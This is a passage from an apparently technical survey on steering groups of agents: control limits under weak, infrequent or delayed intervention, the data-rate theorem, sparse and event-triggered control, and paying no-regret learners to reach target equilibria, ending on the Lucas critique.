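The last result suggests that intervening on fewer agents can work better as well as require fewer resources, perhaps because agents pursuing the same additional goal interfere with one another. In a four-player version of Hanabi, guiding one player also scored higher than guiding all four.

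The benefit was sensitive to unexpected errors in what the agents observed. The guided team kept its lead when the researchers added noise to the players' beliefs about their cards during both training and testing. But when they added a tenth as much noise during testing only, it did no better than an unguided team whose members shared what they had learned.

These teams are also easier to steer than most agents an authority has to govern, because all the members want the team to succeed and the additional goal never conflicts with the main one. The researchers also have to know in advance how the agents influence one another.

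The researchers chose the target agent by hand, so the experiments do not test a method for finding the best one. However, one experiment shows that the fastest agent, which seems the obvious choice, can be the wrong one. In the landmark task, the researchers made one of the three agents five times as fast as the others. Guiding one of the slower agents helped the team slightly more than guiding the fast one, apparently because the main difficulty was coordination between the two slow agents.

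## Limits on the strength, frequency and speed of intervention

An authority that has chosen the right agents can still fail because it is too weak, acts too rarely or acts too late. How much these limits matter depends mainly on whether a problem grows when left alone.

Suppose a quantity's deviation from its target doubles every step unless someone corrects it. The number of infected computers can grow this way early in the spread of a virus. An authority can reduce the deviation by at most M each time it acts.

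### Strength and frequency

If the authority acts at the end of every step, a deviation of x becomes 2x − M, so it does not grow as long as x is at most M. A deviation of 0.9M falls to 0.8M, 0.6M, 0.2M and then zero. A deviation of 1.1M rises to 1.2M, 1.4M and 1.8M, and keeps growing despite the authority's interventions.

Now suppose the authority acts only at the end of every k steps. The deviation doubles k times before each correction, so x becomes 2ᵏx − M. For the deviation not to grow from one correction to the next, we need 2ᵏx − M ≤ x, or

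x ≤ M/(2ᵏ − 1)

| Steps between corrections | Largest deviation the authority can hold | Correction needed to hold a deviation of 1 | Average correction per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | M/7 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | M/31 | 31 | 6.2 |
| 10 | M/1,023 | 1,023 | 102 |

Acting less often takes more effort in total, because each correction has to undo growth that an earlier one would have prevented. The penalty is much smaller when deviations grow slowly. If a deviation grows by a factor of g per step, the largest one the authority can hold is M/(gᵏ − 1), where M is the largest correction it can make at once and k is the number of steps between corrections. At 10% growth per step, it can hold a deviation of 10M by acting every step and still 1.6M by acting every five steps.

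New disturbances lower the limit further. If each step can add up to B to the deviation, and these additions also double at each later step, they can add a total of (2ᵏ − 1)B over the k steps between corrections. The limit is then M/(2ᵏ − 1) − B. An authority that acts every five steps can guarantee to hold a deviation only if it can correct more than 31 times the largest single disturbance.

### Delay

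In continuous time, a deviation x grows at a rate of ax, and the authority pushes back with a force of up to M. The deviation shrinks only if ax is less than M, so the authority can recover only from deviations below M/a. If it waits for a time τ before acting, the deviation first grows to x·e^(aτ), and this has to be below M/a. The original deviation must therefore be below

(M/a) × e^(−aτ)

If the deviation doubles every hour, a is about 0.69 and the limit is 1.44M with no delay. Each hour of delay halves the limit, to 0.72M after one hour and 0.18M after three, so an authority that takes three hours to act needs eight times the force of one that acts immediately. A committee that must collect several signatures in an emergency may gain more from a quicker procedure than from stronger powers.

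An authority that is barely strong enough to correct a deviation also takes a long time to do so. At full force, it removes a deviation of half the limit in one hour, one of 90% of the limit in 3.3 hours, and one of 99% in 6.6 hours.

### The data-rate theorem

So far the authority has known the deviation exactly. Suppose instead that it has unlimited force but learns about the deviation only through short messages.

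If the deviation is between −1 and 1, it will be between −2 and 2 after doubling. A one-bit message can tell the authority whether it is positive or negative, and the authority can then push it by 1 in the opposite direction, which brings it back to between −1 and 1. One bit per step exactly cancels the doubling but leaves no capacity to correct new disturbances. If these can be as large as B, the range of possible deviations widens by B on each side at every step.

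With m possible messages per step, the authority can divide the range into m parts, and the largest possible deviation settles at B/(1 − 2/m). That limit is 3B with three messages and 2B with four. Even perfect information cannot reduce it below B, because the authority learns of a disturbance only after it has happened.

The data-rate theorem generalises this. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with the version for systems with several variables and bounded disturbances, and Nair and Evans with extending it to unbounded ones. It says that the authority can stabilise the system only if it receives more bits per step than

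Σ log₂ |λᵢ|

Each λᵢ is the factor by which one type of deviation is multiplied at each step, and the sum includes only factors larger than 1 in size. In the example, log₂ 2 = 1, so the authority needs more than one bit per step. A system with factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.8 needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step, since the third deviation shrinks without intervention and adds nothing to the sum. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* explains the sum by showing that each growing deviation requires its own reliable stream of messages.

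Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, found that if the number of different messages has to be the same at every step, the fewest the authority needs is the first whole number above the growth factor. When deviations double at each step, it needs three. If they grow by any factor below 2, one bit per step is enough, even if a disturbance is occasionally enormous. Most of the bits in their method indicate the direction of the deviation, but every so often one indicates whether the deviation is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the authority stops correcting and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the deviation.

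This is a version of the problem of Ashby's general, who had enough troops but too few signallers. The theorem assumes unlimited force, so an authority with limited force and limited information needs enough of both. If deviations double and disturbances have no upper limit, a disturbance will eventually push the system too far for a limited force to correct, however good the information is.

### When a small force is enough

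A deviation that stays the same when left alone is much easier to correct. If it has size x and each correction reduces it by M, the authority removes it after x/M corrections. Weak or infrequent corrections take longer but still remove it.

*Sparse Stabilization and Control of Alignment Models* (Caponigro, Fornasier and colleagues, 2012) proves a similar result for groups of agents that imitate one another. Each agent gradually adjusts its velocity towards the others', giving more weight to nearby agents. The agents could be birds in a flock, but "velocity" can also stand for an opinion. Overall disagreement never grows, but it can stop shrinking if the agents drift too far apart to influence one another.

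In an example with two agents on a line, v is their relative velocity, x is the distance between them, and v + arctan x stays constant. If the agents start at the same point with a relative velocity of 1, their velocities converge and the distance between them approaches tan 1, or about 1.56. If they start with a relative velocity of 2, they keep moving apart forever, because arctan x is always less than π/2 (about 1.57) and v therefore never falls below about 0.43.

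An authority can prevent this with an arbitrarily small force, acting on only one agent at a time. It finds the agent whose velocity is furthest from the average, pushes that agent towards the average with the full force M, and stops once the group is close enough to agreement to reach it without further intervention.

The rule works because the researchers measure disagreement as the average squared difference between the agents' velocities and the mean. A unit of force reduces the squared difference at a rate of 6 for an agent 3 away from the mean, but at a rate of 2 for an agent 1 away. Force therefore reduces disagreement fastest when applied to the agent furthest from the mean. With the research subsidies studied by Galeotti and colleagues, by contrast, each further change to the same agent cost more than the last, so it was better to spread the budget.

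With N agents, the one furthest out is at least √V from the mean, so √V falls at a rate of at least M/N. The authority therefore needs to act for at most

(N/M) × (√V₀ − γ)

where V₀ is the initial value of V and γ is a level of disagreement from which the group will align without help. For 20 agents with √V₀ = 1, this is less than 20 units of time when M is 1 and less than 200 when M is 0.1. A weak authority also has to reach a lower γ, since the agents may drift further apart while it works.

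In a simulation with 20 agents that did not align by themselves, the rule took 22.3 units of time to bring them to a state from which they would align without further intervention. Spreading the force over all 20 agents took 27.6 units.

Followed literally, the rule can require the authority to switch endlessly between two agents that are equally far from the mean. Caponigro and colleagues avoid this by letting the authority choose a new agent only at regular intervals. The method still works if the intervals are short enough, though the bound on the time roughly doubles. There is a limit on frequency here too, because an authority that pushes one agent for too long without reassessing can drive that agent past the mean.

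*Sparse stabilization of mean-field agent dynamics through a three-operator splitting method* (2025) plans the whole intervention in advance and adds a penalty that favours acting on few agents. In its test with 20 agents, a higher penalty slowed alignment. This is compatible with the earlier simulation. Caponigro and colleagues compared strategies with the same total force, whereas this kind of penalty also discourages using force at all.

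*Sparse Control of Multiagent Systems* (Bongini and Fornasier, 2016) shows that agents always align without an authority if each also steers towards the true average velocity of the group. But this requires every agent to know the average at every moment. If agents estimate it from their neighbours, the extra steering generally does little to guarantee alignment. The problem is caused by differences between the agents' errors, since agents that all make the same error can still align.

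A small force is not enough for every kind of group. Bongini and Fornasier also study agents that attract one another at a distance and repel one another when close. Acting on one agent at a time keeps such a group together from a much wider range of starting conditions, but not all.

An authority can sometimes stabilise a system without any force, by changing who influences whom. *Tempological Control of Network Dynamics* (Zhang and Cornelius, 2025) simulates networks of oscillators that should all move in step. The authority has a fixed list of connection patterns, each of which would eventually drive the oscillators out of step if left in place. It repeatedly switches to whichever pattern currently reduces the disagreement fastest, but must wait a minimum time between switches.

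The authority almost always succeeded when its list had enough patterns to give it a sufficient variety of responses. With only ten patterns for 20 oscillators, a given list usually worked from either nearly every starting point or almost none. How far the oscillators were from agreement at the start made little difference.

### Acting when a threshold is crossed

Under a fixed schedule, an authority uses some corrections on deviations that are still small and has to wait to correct large ones. Suppose the authority in the doubling example acts every three steps, and a deviation of M/4 appears just after a correction. The deviation reaches 2M before the next correction, which reduces it to M. It then grows to 8M by the following correction, and the authority has lost control.

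An event-triggered authority acts only when the deviation reaches a threshold. With a threshold of M, it would act after two steps and remove the deviation completely. Event-triggering reduces the number of interventions but not the amount of monitoring, because the authority still has to observe the system at every step.

*Linear Quadratic Control With Event-Based Control Actions* (Nishida and Okano, 2026) proves that choosing when to act can be at least as good as following a fixed schedule with the same number of actions. The controller plans a few steps at a time. If it may act twice in six steps, it picks whichever of the 15 possible timings has the lowest expected cost, assuming it will return to the fixed schedule afterwards. The cost includes both the deviations and the effort of correcting them. Since the fixed schedule is one of the 15 options, the controller never does worse on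 average, and under some further conditions it does strictly better.

Another version penalizes each action instead of fixing the number of actions. In a test controlling two masses joined by a spring, it acted often during the first 100 steps and rarely after that. It performed better than periodic control with a similar number of actions, although the two-mass system did not meet the conditions for a guaranteed improvement.

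The moment a threshold is crossed also carries information. Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, consider a sensor that sends a message whenever the authority's estimate of the deviation is wrong by a set amount. If the message arrives immediately, its timing reveals the size of the error, and a single bit gives the direction. The authority can then stabilise the system with messages so rare that they average far less than one bit per doubling time. The data-rate theorem still holds, because it applies to all the information the authority receives, including the timing.

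Delay reduces this advantage because the authority no longer knows exactly when the sensor sent the message. Once the delay can be as long as one doubling time, the messages must carry as many bits as the data-rate theorem requires, and with longer delays they must carry more. These results are for systems without new disturbances.

Delay can also make the trigger fail. Astri, Saleem and Zhang (2026), in *Event-Triggered Pinning Impulsive Control of Complex Networks with Actuation Delays*, simulate eight connected electronic circuits and correct only three of them. When one of the three crosses a threshold, the controller calculates a correction from that circuit's state at that moment, but the correction takes effect only after a delay. The threshold falls over time to bring the circuits closer to the target.

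With a delay of 2 milliseconds, all eight circuits stabilized. With a delay of 55 milliseconds, the deviations grew so much during the delay that a correction no longer brought them back below the threshold. The controller acted only when a deviation crossed the threshold, so it stopped acting when correction was most needed. A rule that keeps acting for as long as the deviation is above the threshold would at least avoid this problem.

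Astri and colleagues prove that this network is stable for delays of up to about 4 milliseconds. Longer delays may also be safe, but 10 milliseconds was too long when the five uncorrected circuits started further from the target. Astri and colleagues also prove a minimum time between corrections, so the rule can never require infinitely many in a finite time.

### How far this applies to strategic agents

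The average advantage of event triggering depends on disturbances being independent of the authority's rule. In *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ₂ gain of H∞ optimal periodic control*, Antunes and Hespanha (2023) consider a sensor that decides when to send measurements to a controller. They prove that no triggering rule can both limit the effect of the worst disturbance better than the best periodic controller and send fewer messages on average. For every rule, some disturbance removes at least one of these advantages, and an opponent who knows the rule could look for it.

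Strategic agents can also exploit a fixed schedule. If the authority acts every three steps, a deviation that appears right after a correction needs to be only just above M/7 to escape control, while one that appears one step before the next correction must exceed 4M/7. Agents who know the schedule therefore need only a quarter of the effort if they act right after a correction. The authority can prevent this by hiding its schedule, as an inspector might. A known threshold has a different weakness, since agents can stay just below it indefinitely.

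The growth factor depends on what agents expect. If they believe the authority will succeed, growth might slow from a factor of 2 to 1.5 per step. With a correction every three steps, this would raise the limit from M/7 to about M/2.4. If they instead hurry to act before the authority does, and the factor rises to 3, the limit falls to M/26. An estimate of the growth factor from a time without intervention can therefore be badly wrong once intervention begins.

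The result that any force is enough applies least well to selfish agents. Caponigro and colleagues contrast their model with games in which each agent pursues its own goal. Their agents imitate one another, so a group that has reached agreement stays in agreement without further intervention. Drivers on Pigou's two roads have no such tendency, and a payment worth a tenth of an hour for taking the wide road moves only a tenth of them onto it, however long the authority keeps paying. Among selfish agents, a temporary intervention has a lasting effect only if it leads to another equilibrium, as it could in Roughgarden's network with four players.

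The formulas also assume that the authority knows how the system behaves. *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention* (2026) notes that social networks are especially hard to model accurately, partly because of strategic behaviour. It therefore calculates where to concentrate resources and how much to use, but does not prescribe the exact intervention at each moment. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that when growth rates vary with the state of the system, keeping it near a target is a fundamentally different problem from bringing it back from any state.

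The impossibility results are more robust than the guarantees. If agents can and will at least double a deviation at every step, an authority that can correct it by only M every five steps cannot contain a deviation larger than M/31, whatever the agents' motives. But a deviation below M/31 is safe only if the agents cannot more than double it in a step.

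## Steering learning agents on a limited budget

An authority can change the habits of learning agents by changing the rewards for their actions, either through an agent it controls or through payments. The budget it needs depends on how long the agents can resist.

### Regret

Researchers usually measure how well an agent learns by its regret, the difference between what the best single action would have earned it and what it earned. Suppose a driver commutes for five days and picks a road each morning.

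| Travel time in minutes | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide road | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Narrow road | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 240 |
| Driver's actual trip | 60 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 280 |

Driving the narrow road every day would have taken 240 minutes, so the driver's regret is 40 minutes, or 8 minutes a day. A driver who guessed the faster road every morning would have needed 220 minutes and had a regret of −20 minutes.

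An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other agents do. With many standard algorithms, the total regret after T rounds is at most about √T when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the average is at most about 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

A bound on regret limits how often the agent can resist an incentive. If one action always earns at least 0.1 more than any other, each round in which the agent chooses another action adds at least 0.1 to its regret. An agent with a regret of at most 100 can therefore choose another action in at most 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds.

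### Teaching without payments

Brafman and Tennenholtz study an authority that controls one agent, the teacher, and uses it to change the behavior of another, the student. The two repeatedly play a game in which each has two actions. The teacher knows the payoffs and sees what the student does, but cannot pay it. The student starts out knowing nothing about the payoffs and learns from the ones it receives.

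The teacher wants the student to adopt the "good" one of its two actions. This is easy if the good action is better for the student against at least one of the teacher's actions, because the teacher can keep playing that action. Teaching cannot work if the lowest payoff from the bad action is above the highest payoff from the good one. For example, if the good action earns 3 or −2, depending on the teacher, and the bad one earns 5 or 6, the student will learn to prefer the bad action whatever the teacher does. A payment of 10 for every good action would change this, but the authority would have to keep paying, because the student would go back to the bad action once the payments stopped.

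The prisoner's dilemma lies between these cases. In most of the experiments, the student's payoffs were:

| | Teacher cooperates | Teacher defects |
|---|---|---|
| Student cooperates | 10 | −13 |
| Student defects | 13 | −6 |

The student earns more by defecting, whichever action the teacher takes. If the teacher could always match the student's choice, cooperating would earn the student 10 and defecting −6. But both choose at the same time, so the teacher has to predict the student's choice or respond to it in the next round.

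Brafman and Tennenholtz tested two kinds of student. The simple one keeps a value for each action. After using an action, it replaces that value with 90% of the old value plus 10% of the latest payoff. The other, a Q-learner, also remembers what both agents did in the previous round and takes future payoffs into account, giving each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Both usually choose the action with the higher value but sometimes experiment.

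One teaching method is tit-for-tat, in which the teacher copies the student's previous action. Suppose the student cooperates half the time, so the teacher does too. Cooperating then earns the student (10 − 13)/2 = −1.5 on average in the current round, and defecting earns (13 − 6)/2 = 3.5. But the teacher will copy the student's current action in the next round, when the student can expect (10 + 13)/2 = 11.5 if it cooperates now and (−13 − 6)/2 = −9.5 if it defects.

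| What the student counts | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| The current round only | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| The next round too, with a weight of 0.9 | 8.85 | −5.05 |

Tit-for-tat should therefore fail with the simple student and work with the Q-learner, and it largely did. The Q-learner cooperated in nearly every round if it experimented often. It cooperated less if it rarely experimented, presumably because it had few chances to discover that cooperation was rewarded. Brafman and Tennenholtz also tried other payoffs and other weights on the future. When the comparison in the table's second row favoured defecting, Q-learners almost always cooperated less than 20% of the time. When it favoured cooperating by more than 4, most of them cooperated more than 65% of the time.

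A teacher that knows how the simple student learns can do much better than tit-for-tat, because it can track the student's two values and predict its choices. Brafman and Tennenholtz computed a nearly optimal policy for about 40,000 combinations of values. Under that policy, students that rarely experimented cooperated almost all the time. The same calculation for even the simplest Q-learner would have involved about 10¹⁸ combinations.

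A teacher can also benefit from a student's habit after it stops teaching that habit. In another game, two agents push a block, and each would rather have the other push hard. The student learns to push hard if the teacher pushes gently, but then only the student is pushing hard. Brafman and Tennenholtz had the teacher push gently for a while and then switch to pushing hard. The student learned slowly and mostly kept its habit, even though pushing gently would now have earned it 6 instead of 3. If the teacher always pushes gently, the two can make at most 10,000 hard pushes in 10,000 rounds. With a well-timed switch, they made many more, while two ordinary learners made only 7,618.

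### The steering problem

An authority that can pay the agents does not need to take part in the game. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2024) studies the "steering problem", in which the authority is a mediator that wants the agents to reach a particular Nash equilibrium. The mediator's payments may shrink once the agents get there, because no agent gains by deviating from an equilibrium on its own.

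Suppose two companies repeatedly choose between an old technical standard, A, and a new one, B. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both use B, 0.5 if both use A, and 0 if they differ. Agreeing on either standard is an equilibrium, so companies that have learned to use A may never switch. The mediator wants both to use B.

The mediator knows the game and an upper limit on the players' regret, but not how they learn. In each of T rounds, it offers every player a payment that depends on how everyone plays, but it cannot fine anyone. It succeeds if, as T grows, the average payment per round approaches zero and the players' observed behaviour approaches the target. There may be a cap on its payments in each round, in total, or both.

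Any fixed total budget fails to steer the players if the game goes on long enough. The players' permitted regret keeps growing, so they can eventually ignore any incentive the budget can pay for. Zhang and colleagues prove this by describing players who keep their regret below 2√T over T rounds but almost never leave the bad equilibrium.

The proof works as follows when the total budget is 50. For the first 2,500 rounds, the companies play any equilibrium of the game with the payments added, so they have no regret. After that, they both use A whenever this is an equilibrium under the payments on offer. When it is not, the mediator must be offering one of them more than 0.5 to switch, and they choose actions that collect more than 0.5. The budget covers fewer than 100 such rounds. These rounds can increase the companies' regret by at most 100, measured relative to the largest possible payoff,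 but 2√T is above 100 after the first 2,500 rounds. The companies therefore use A in all but at most 2,600 rounds, so in a game of a million rounds they use A more than 99.7% of the time.

### A payment rule for simple games

A total budget that grows with T can succeed even if the average payment shrinks to zero. In games where everyone chooses once per round, at the same time, the mediator can use a simple rule. A player who plays its part in the target gets a small bonus, α, and an additional 1 if some other player does not. Everyone else gets nothing. With a bonus of 0.1, the two companies face these payoffs:

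| The other company uses | Payoff from A | Payoff from B, with payments |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 + 1.1 = 1.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

The rule works in any such game with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the others play their parts, a player cannot gain by deviating because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus makes deviating strictly worse. If the others deviate, playing its part can lower the player's payoff by at most 1, which the additional payment offsets. Playing its part is therefore always better by at least α. The additional payment resembles the promises that make an equilibrium free to implement among rational agents, but learners also need the bonus, which they actually receive in every round.

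A larger bonus limits deviations more tightly but can cost the mediator more in bonus payments. Suppose each company's regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds. With a bonus of α, each company can deviate in at most 100/α rounds. The mediator pays each company up to 10,000α in bonuses and up to 100/α in compensation for the other's deviations. A bonus of 0.5 limits each company to at most 200 deviations but can cost up to 5,000 per company in bonuses. A bonus of 0.01 reduces that maximum to 100, but each company could then deviate in all 10,000 rounds. At 0.1, the bonuses and the compensation can each cost up to 1,000 per company.

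In general, the best bonus shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), and so do the guaranteed limits on the average payment and on deviations from the target. Ignoring constant factors, the payments are then:

| Rounds | Average payment | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 32,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

The constants matter in practice. For two players whose regret after T rounds is at most √T, the proven upper bound on the average payment is 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and does not fall to 0.1 until about 10 million. Real learners may respond much sooner, since the bound covers the worst behaviour their regret allows.

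### When the mediator sees only the path of play

In many games the players move one after another, so a strategy must specify what a player would do in every situation it might face. If the mediator sees these complete strategies, a constant cap on payments per round is enough, and the average payment again shrinks like T^(−1/4). But the mediator usually sees only the moves the players actually make, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no constant cap is then enough for every game.

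The proof uses a hunting game with n players. Each player chooses to hunt stag or hare without knowing whether it is hunting alone or with the others. Each player has probability 1/(n + 1) of being the lone hunter, who gets 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag, while the others get nothing. With the remaining probability of 1/(n + 1), all the players hunt together, choosing in order from a random starting player. If everyone chooses stag, everyone gets 1, but as soon as someone chooses hare, the hunt ends and nobody gets anything.

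It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose stag, and also for everyone to choose hare. The first gives the players twice as much on average. Suppose they are in the second. A player who switches to stag loses 1/2 whenever it hunts alone, and the mediator has two ways to make up for this:

- It can pay the player for choosing stag alone. But this still happens regularly once everyone hunts stag, so the mediator would have to keep paying and its average payment would not approach zero.
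- It can pay the player for choosing stag in a group hunt that the next player then spoils. This never happens once everyone hunts stag, so the payment eventually costs nothing. But while the others still hunt hare, the mediator sees the player choose stag in a group hunt only if that player goes first. This is n times rarer than hunting alone, so the payment has to be n/2.

With 100 players, the mediator would have to offer 50 times the highest payoff in the game. Any constant cap on payments would be too low for a large enough group. A mediator that saw players' complete strategies would not have this problem, because it would know that a player had been willing to hunt stag even when someone else spoiled the hunt first.

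Steering becomes possible again if the cap may grow with the number of rounds. The mediator pays everyone a small bonus if all the moves it sees follow the target. If someone departs from the target, it pays a large amount to each player who did not. The cap grows like T^(1/8), the average payment shrinks like T^(−1/8), and the gap between actual and target play shrinks like T^(−1/4). (One informal statement in the paper's introduction assigns the T^(−1/8) rate to complete strategies by mistake.)

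Ignoring constants again, the average payment is 0.32 after 10,000 rounds and takes 100 million rounds to fall to 0.1. By then the mediator may have paid 10 million in total, and it must be able to pay 10 in a single round. In simple games, the average payment falls to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, for a total of 1,000. Better monitoring can therefore save a steering authority a lot of money.

### Steering by advice

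Payments alone cannot steer players to every equilibrium. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they differ, while a third player, who makes no choice, loses 10 whenever they match. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the first two choose at random and so match only half the time. But they can also match in every round without regret. To prevent this, the mediator would have to pay more than 2 for mismatches and keep paying.

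The mediator can solve this by giving advice. In each round it tosses a coin for each of the two players to choose an action, which it recommends privately. A player who expects the other to act at random cannot gain by disobeying, so following the advice is an equilibrium. Following the advice is also a single fixed strategy, so the mediator can steer the players towards it with the same kind of payments as before. Zhang and colleagues show that this works for every Bayes-correlated equilibrium, a form of correlated equilibrium that also covers sequential games and mediators that know more than the players.

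So far the mediator has known its target in advance. If it sees complete strategies, it can instead compute the best equilibrium while it steers the players. The payments and the gap in play then shrink more slowly, like T^(−1/6). Ignoring constants, they reach 0.1 after a million rounds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the version that sees only the path of play on four benchmark games: a three-player form of poker, a game about smuggling and bribery, a small version of Battleship, and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. The players used CFR+, a learning algorithm common in poker research, and the mediator began making payments after ten rounds. It steered the players to the best outcome in every game. A constant cap on payments was enough in most cases, and raising it made steering faster but more expensive.

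These results are consistent with the impossibility proof, which relies on a specially built game and players who resist as much as their regret allows. They suggest that steering ordinary learning algorithms is easier than the theory guarantees. But all the players used the same algorithm, so the tests provide little evidence about other kinds of learners.

### Unknown payoffs

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mediator that may not know what the agents want can find out by paying them. Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 0.7 and 0.3 to it. The mediator starts by paying 1 for either. Whenever the agent uses one action, the mediator slightly lowers the payment for that action and raises the other. The average payments settle near 0.8 and 1.2, where both actions are worth 1.5 to the agent, counting the payment. The difference between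 the two payments, 0.4, is how much more the agent values the first action. The mediator cannot learn the absolute values, but it does not need them, because only differences affect what the agent does.

With several agents, the mediator studies one at a time and pays the others to keep their actions fixed, sending each a signal that names an action and paying 2 for obeying it. An agent that has already earned 1,000 more than any fixed action would have earned it has negative regret, and can ignore incentives for about 1,000 rounds and still have no regret. The signals prevent this because Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that agents have no regret for each signal separately, so an agent cannot use its past success under one signal to ignore another.

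Once it knows the payoffs, the mediator can steer the agents to the outcome that is best for it after subtracting payments. This may mean paying forever, for example if a permanent payment of 0.2 brings the mediator a benefit of 0.5. Over T rounds, the mediator's average result comes within about T^(−1/4) of the best it could guarantee against no-regret learners had it known the payoffs from the start. But learning the whole game takes at least roughly as many rounds as there are combinations of actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, and each additional agent doubles the number. Whether a mediator can steer without learning all the payoffs is an open question.

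Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open whether a mediator that sees only the path of play can find the best equilibrium in a sequential game while steering. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, show that it can for a narrower class of equilibria based on advice, even without knowing the players' payoffs. In simple games, their mediator offers a payment for one action and watches whether the player comes to use it in at least three quarters of the rounds or at most one quarter. If the action is 0.3 worse than the player's best one, the player will adopt it for a payment of 0.75 but not for 0.1. Further tests narrow the range of possible payoff differences. In sequential games, the mediator also has to allow for situations that rarely come up.

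The mediator uses about T^(3/4) rounds for these tests, or 1,000 out of 10,000, and steers with its latest estimates in the rest. Apart from logarithmic factors, the payments and the gap in play shrink at the same rates as when the mediator knows the target in advance and sees only the path. In 20 simulations of a two-player stag hunt, the players learned to obey after a few updates, but the mediator took much longer to learn what to recommend.

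The mediator labels every test as a new "context", and the method relies on the strong assumption that players' experience in one context doesn't affect how they learn in another. But a person who had just seen the payment for an action fall might well expect it to fall again in the next test. Yorulmaz and Başar list weakening this assumption as an open problem.

Other work makes different assumptions about how agents learn. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) considers large populations and assumes that agents have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just from the start. An agent then cannot rely on past success to ignore incentives for long, so separate signals are less important. Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games*, assume that agents' behavior eventually settles as they adapt. The authority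 makes small changes to its incentives, watches how the agents respond, and moves in the direction that improves its results. It does not need to know the agents' payoffs or options, but it may end up with incentives that are better only than similar ones. Maheshwari and colleagues tested the method on a large transport network whose demand the authority did not know.

### Agents that learn strategically

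Agents may foresee the payments and try to increase what they receive. The basic payment rule still works if foresight is the only complication, because its guarantee covers all behaviour with low regret. A single agent also gains nothing by refusing to play its part, since the payments do not depend on earlier rounds and playing its part is the better choice in every round.

Two agents can earn more by cooperating with each other than by obeying the mediator. Suppose each company gets 0.3 if both use B, 0.2 if both use A, and 0 if they differ. With a bonus of 0.1, obeying the mediator earns each company 0.4 per round. But if they take turns using B while the other uses A, each averages 0.55, because the mediator pays 1.1 to whichever company uses B. The mediator has to make that payment every round for as long as the game lasts.

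This behaviour violates the no-regret assumption. A company that always used B while the other continued to alternate would average 0.75, so its regret is 0.2 per round. But the other company would probably stop alternating. Regret is calculated as if the other players' actions were fixed, so behaviour that counts as a mistake may be a profitable agreement, especially if both agents belong to the same owner. As in a single game, if the mediator knows the payoffs precisely enough, it can discourage collusion by promising less compensation. Here, reducing the compensation from 1 to 0.2 would work, because taking turns would then earn each company only 0.15.

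If a mediator sets its payments according to what it learns, even a single agent has a reason to mislead it. Suppose the mediator spends the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds learning how much it must pay an agent to take a certain action, then pays that amount in each of the remaining 9,000. An agent that needs 0.2 could behave as if it needed 0.5. It would lose at most 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 in the first 1,000 rounds and gain 0.3 × 9,000 = 2,700 in the rest.

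If the agent's regret may not exceed 100 during the first 1,000 rounds, it can exaggerate by only about 0.1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a related limit for the mediator, which cannot in general learn payoffs to within ε until the agents' average regret is below about 2ε. The guarantee is therefore sound for agents that keep their regret low, but a patient agent that cares about its total earnings has good reason not to. Some agents also violate the assumption without acting strategically. Brafman and Tennenholtz's simple student, for example, keeps choosing the worse action a fixed share of the time if it never reduces its experimentation.

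An authority that cannot pay a learner is in a weaker position, because the learner can then hide its payoffs while keeping its regret low. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies an "optimizer" that, like Brafman and Tennenholtz's teacher, can influence a learner only through its own actions. The optimizer tries to earn as much as it would by committing to its best fixed strategy against a learner that responds optimally. Earlier research showed that an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this amount if it knows the learner's payoffs.

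Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that an optimizer cannot always steer a learner to the outcome it wants if it doesn't know the learner's payoffs. They construct two games that differ only in those payoffs. For every method the optimizer might use, there is a no-regret learner that keeps the optimizer a fixed amount per round below its goal in one of the games, however long they play. This is true even if the optimizer knows that the game is one of the two.

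Knowing more about how the learner adapts can make steering possible again. If the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the better one, each shift reveals which action it prefers against the optimizer's current strategy. The optimizer can also steer some more complicated learners if it knows their exact learning rule and the size of each adjustment. In both cases, the optimizer spends a small share of the rounds estimating the learner's payoffs, then commits to a single strategy that will still produce the intended response if the estimates are slightly wrong.

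## How agents adapt to being intervened upon

Threats and steering payments depend on estimates of how agents will respond, which authorities usually base on past behaviour. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such estimates can mislead because people choose their behaviour to suit the policy they expect. This argument, which economists call the Lucas critique, implies that a model that forecasts well under one policy may fail under another.

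One of Lucas's examples is the link between inflation and output. A supplier sees the price of its own goods but not the general price level. When its price rises more than expected, it cannot tell whether demand for its goods has grown or all prices have risen. It assumes some of each and produces a little more. Total output is then

output = trend + θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

β measures how strongly suppliers respond to a higher relative price, and θ is the share of an unexpected price change that they attribute to their own market.

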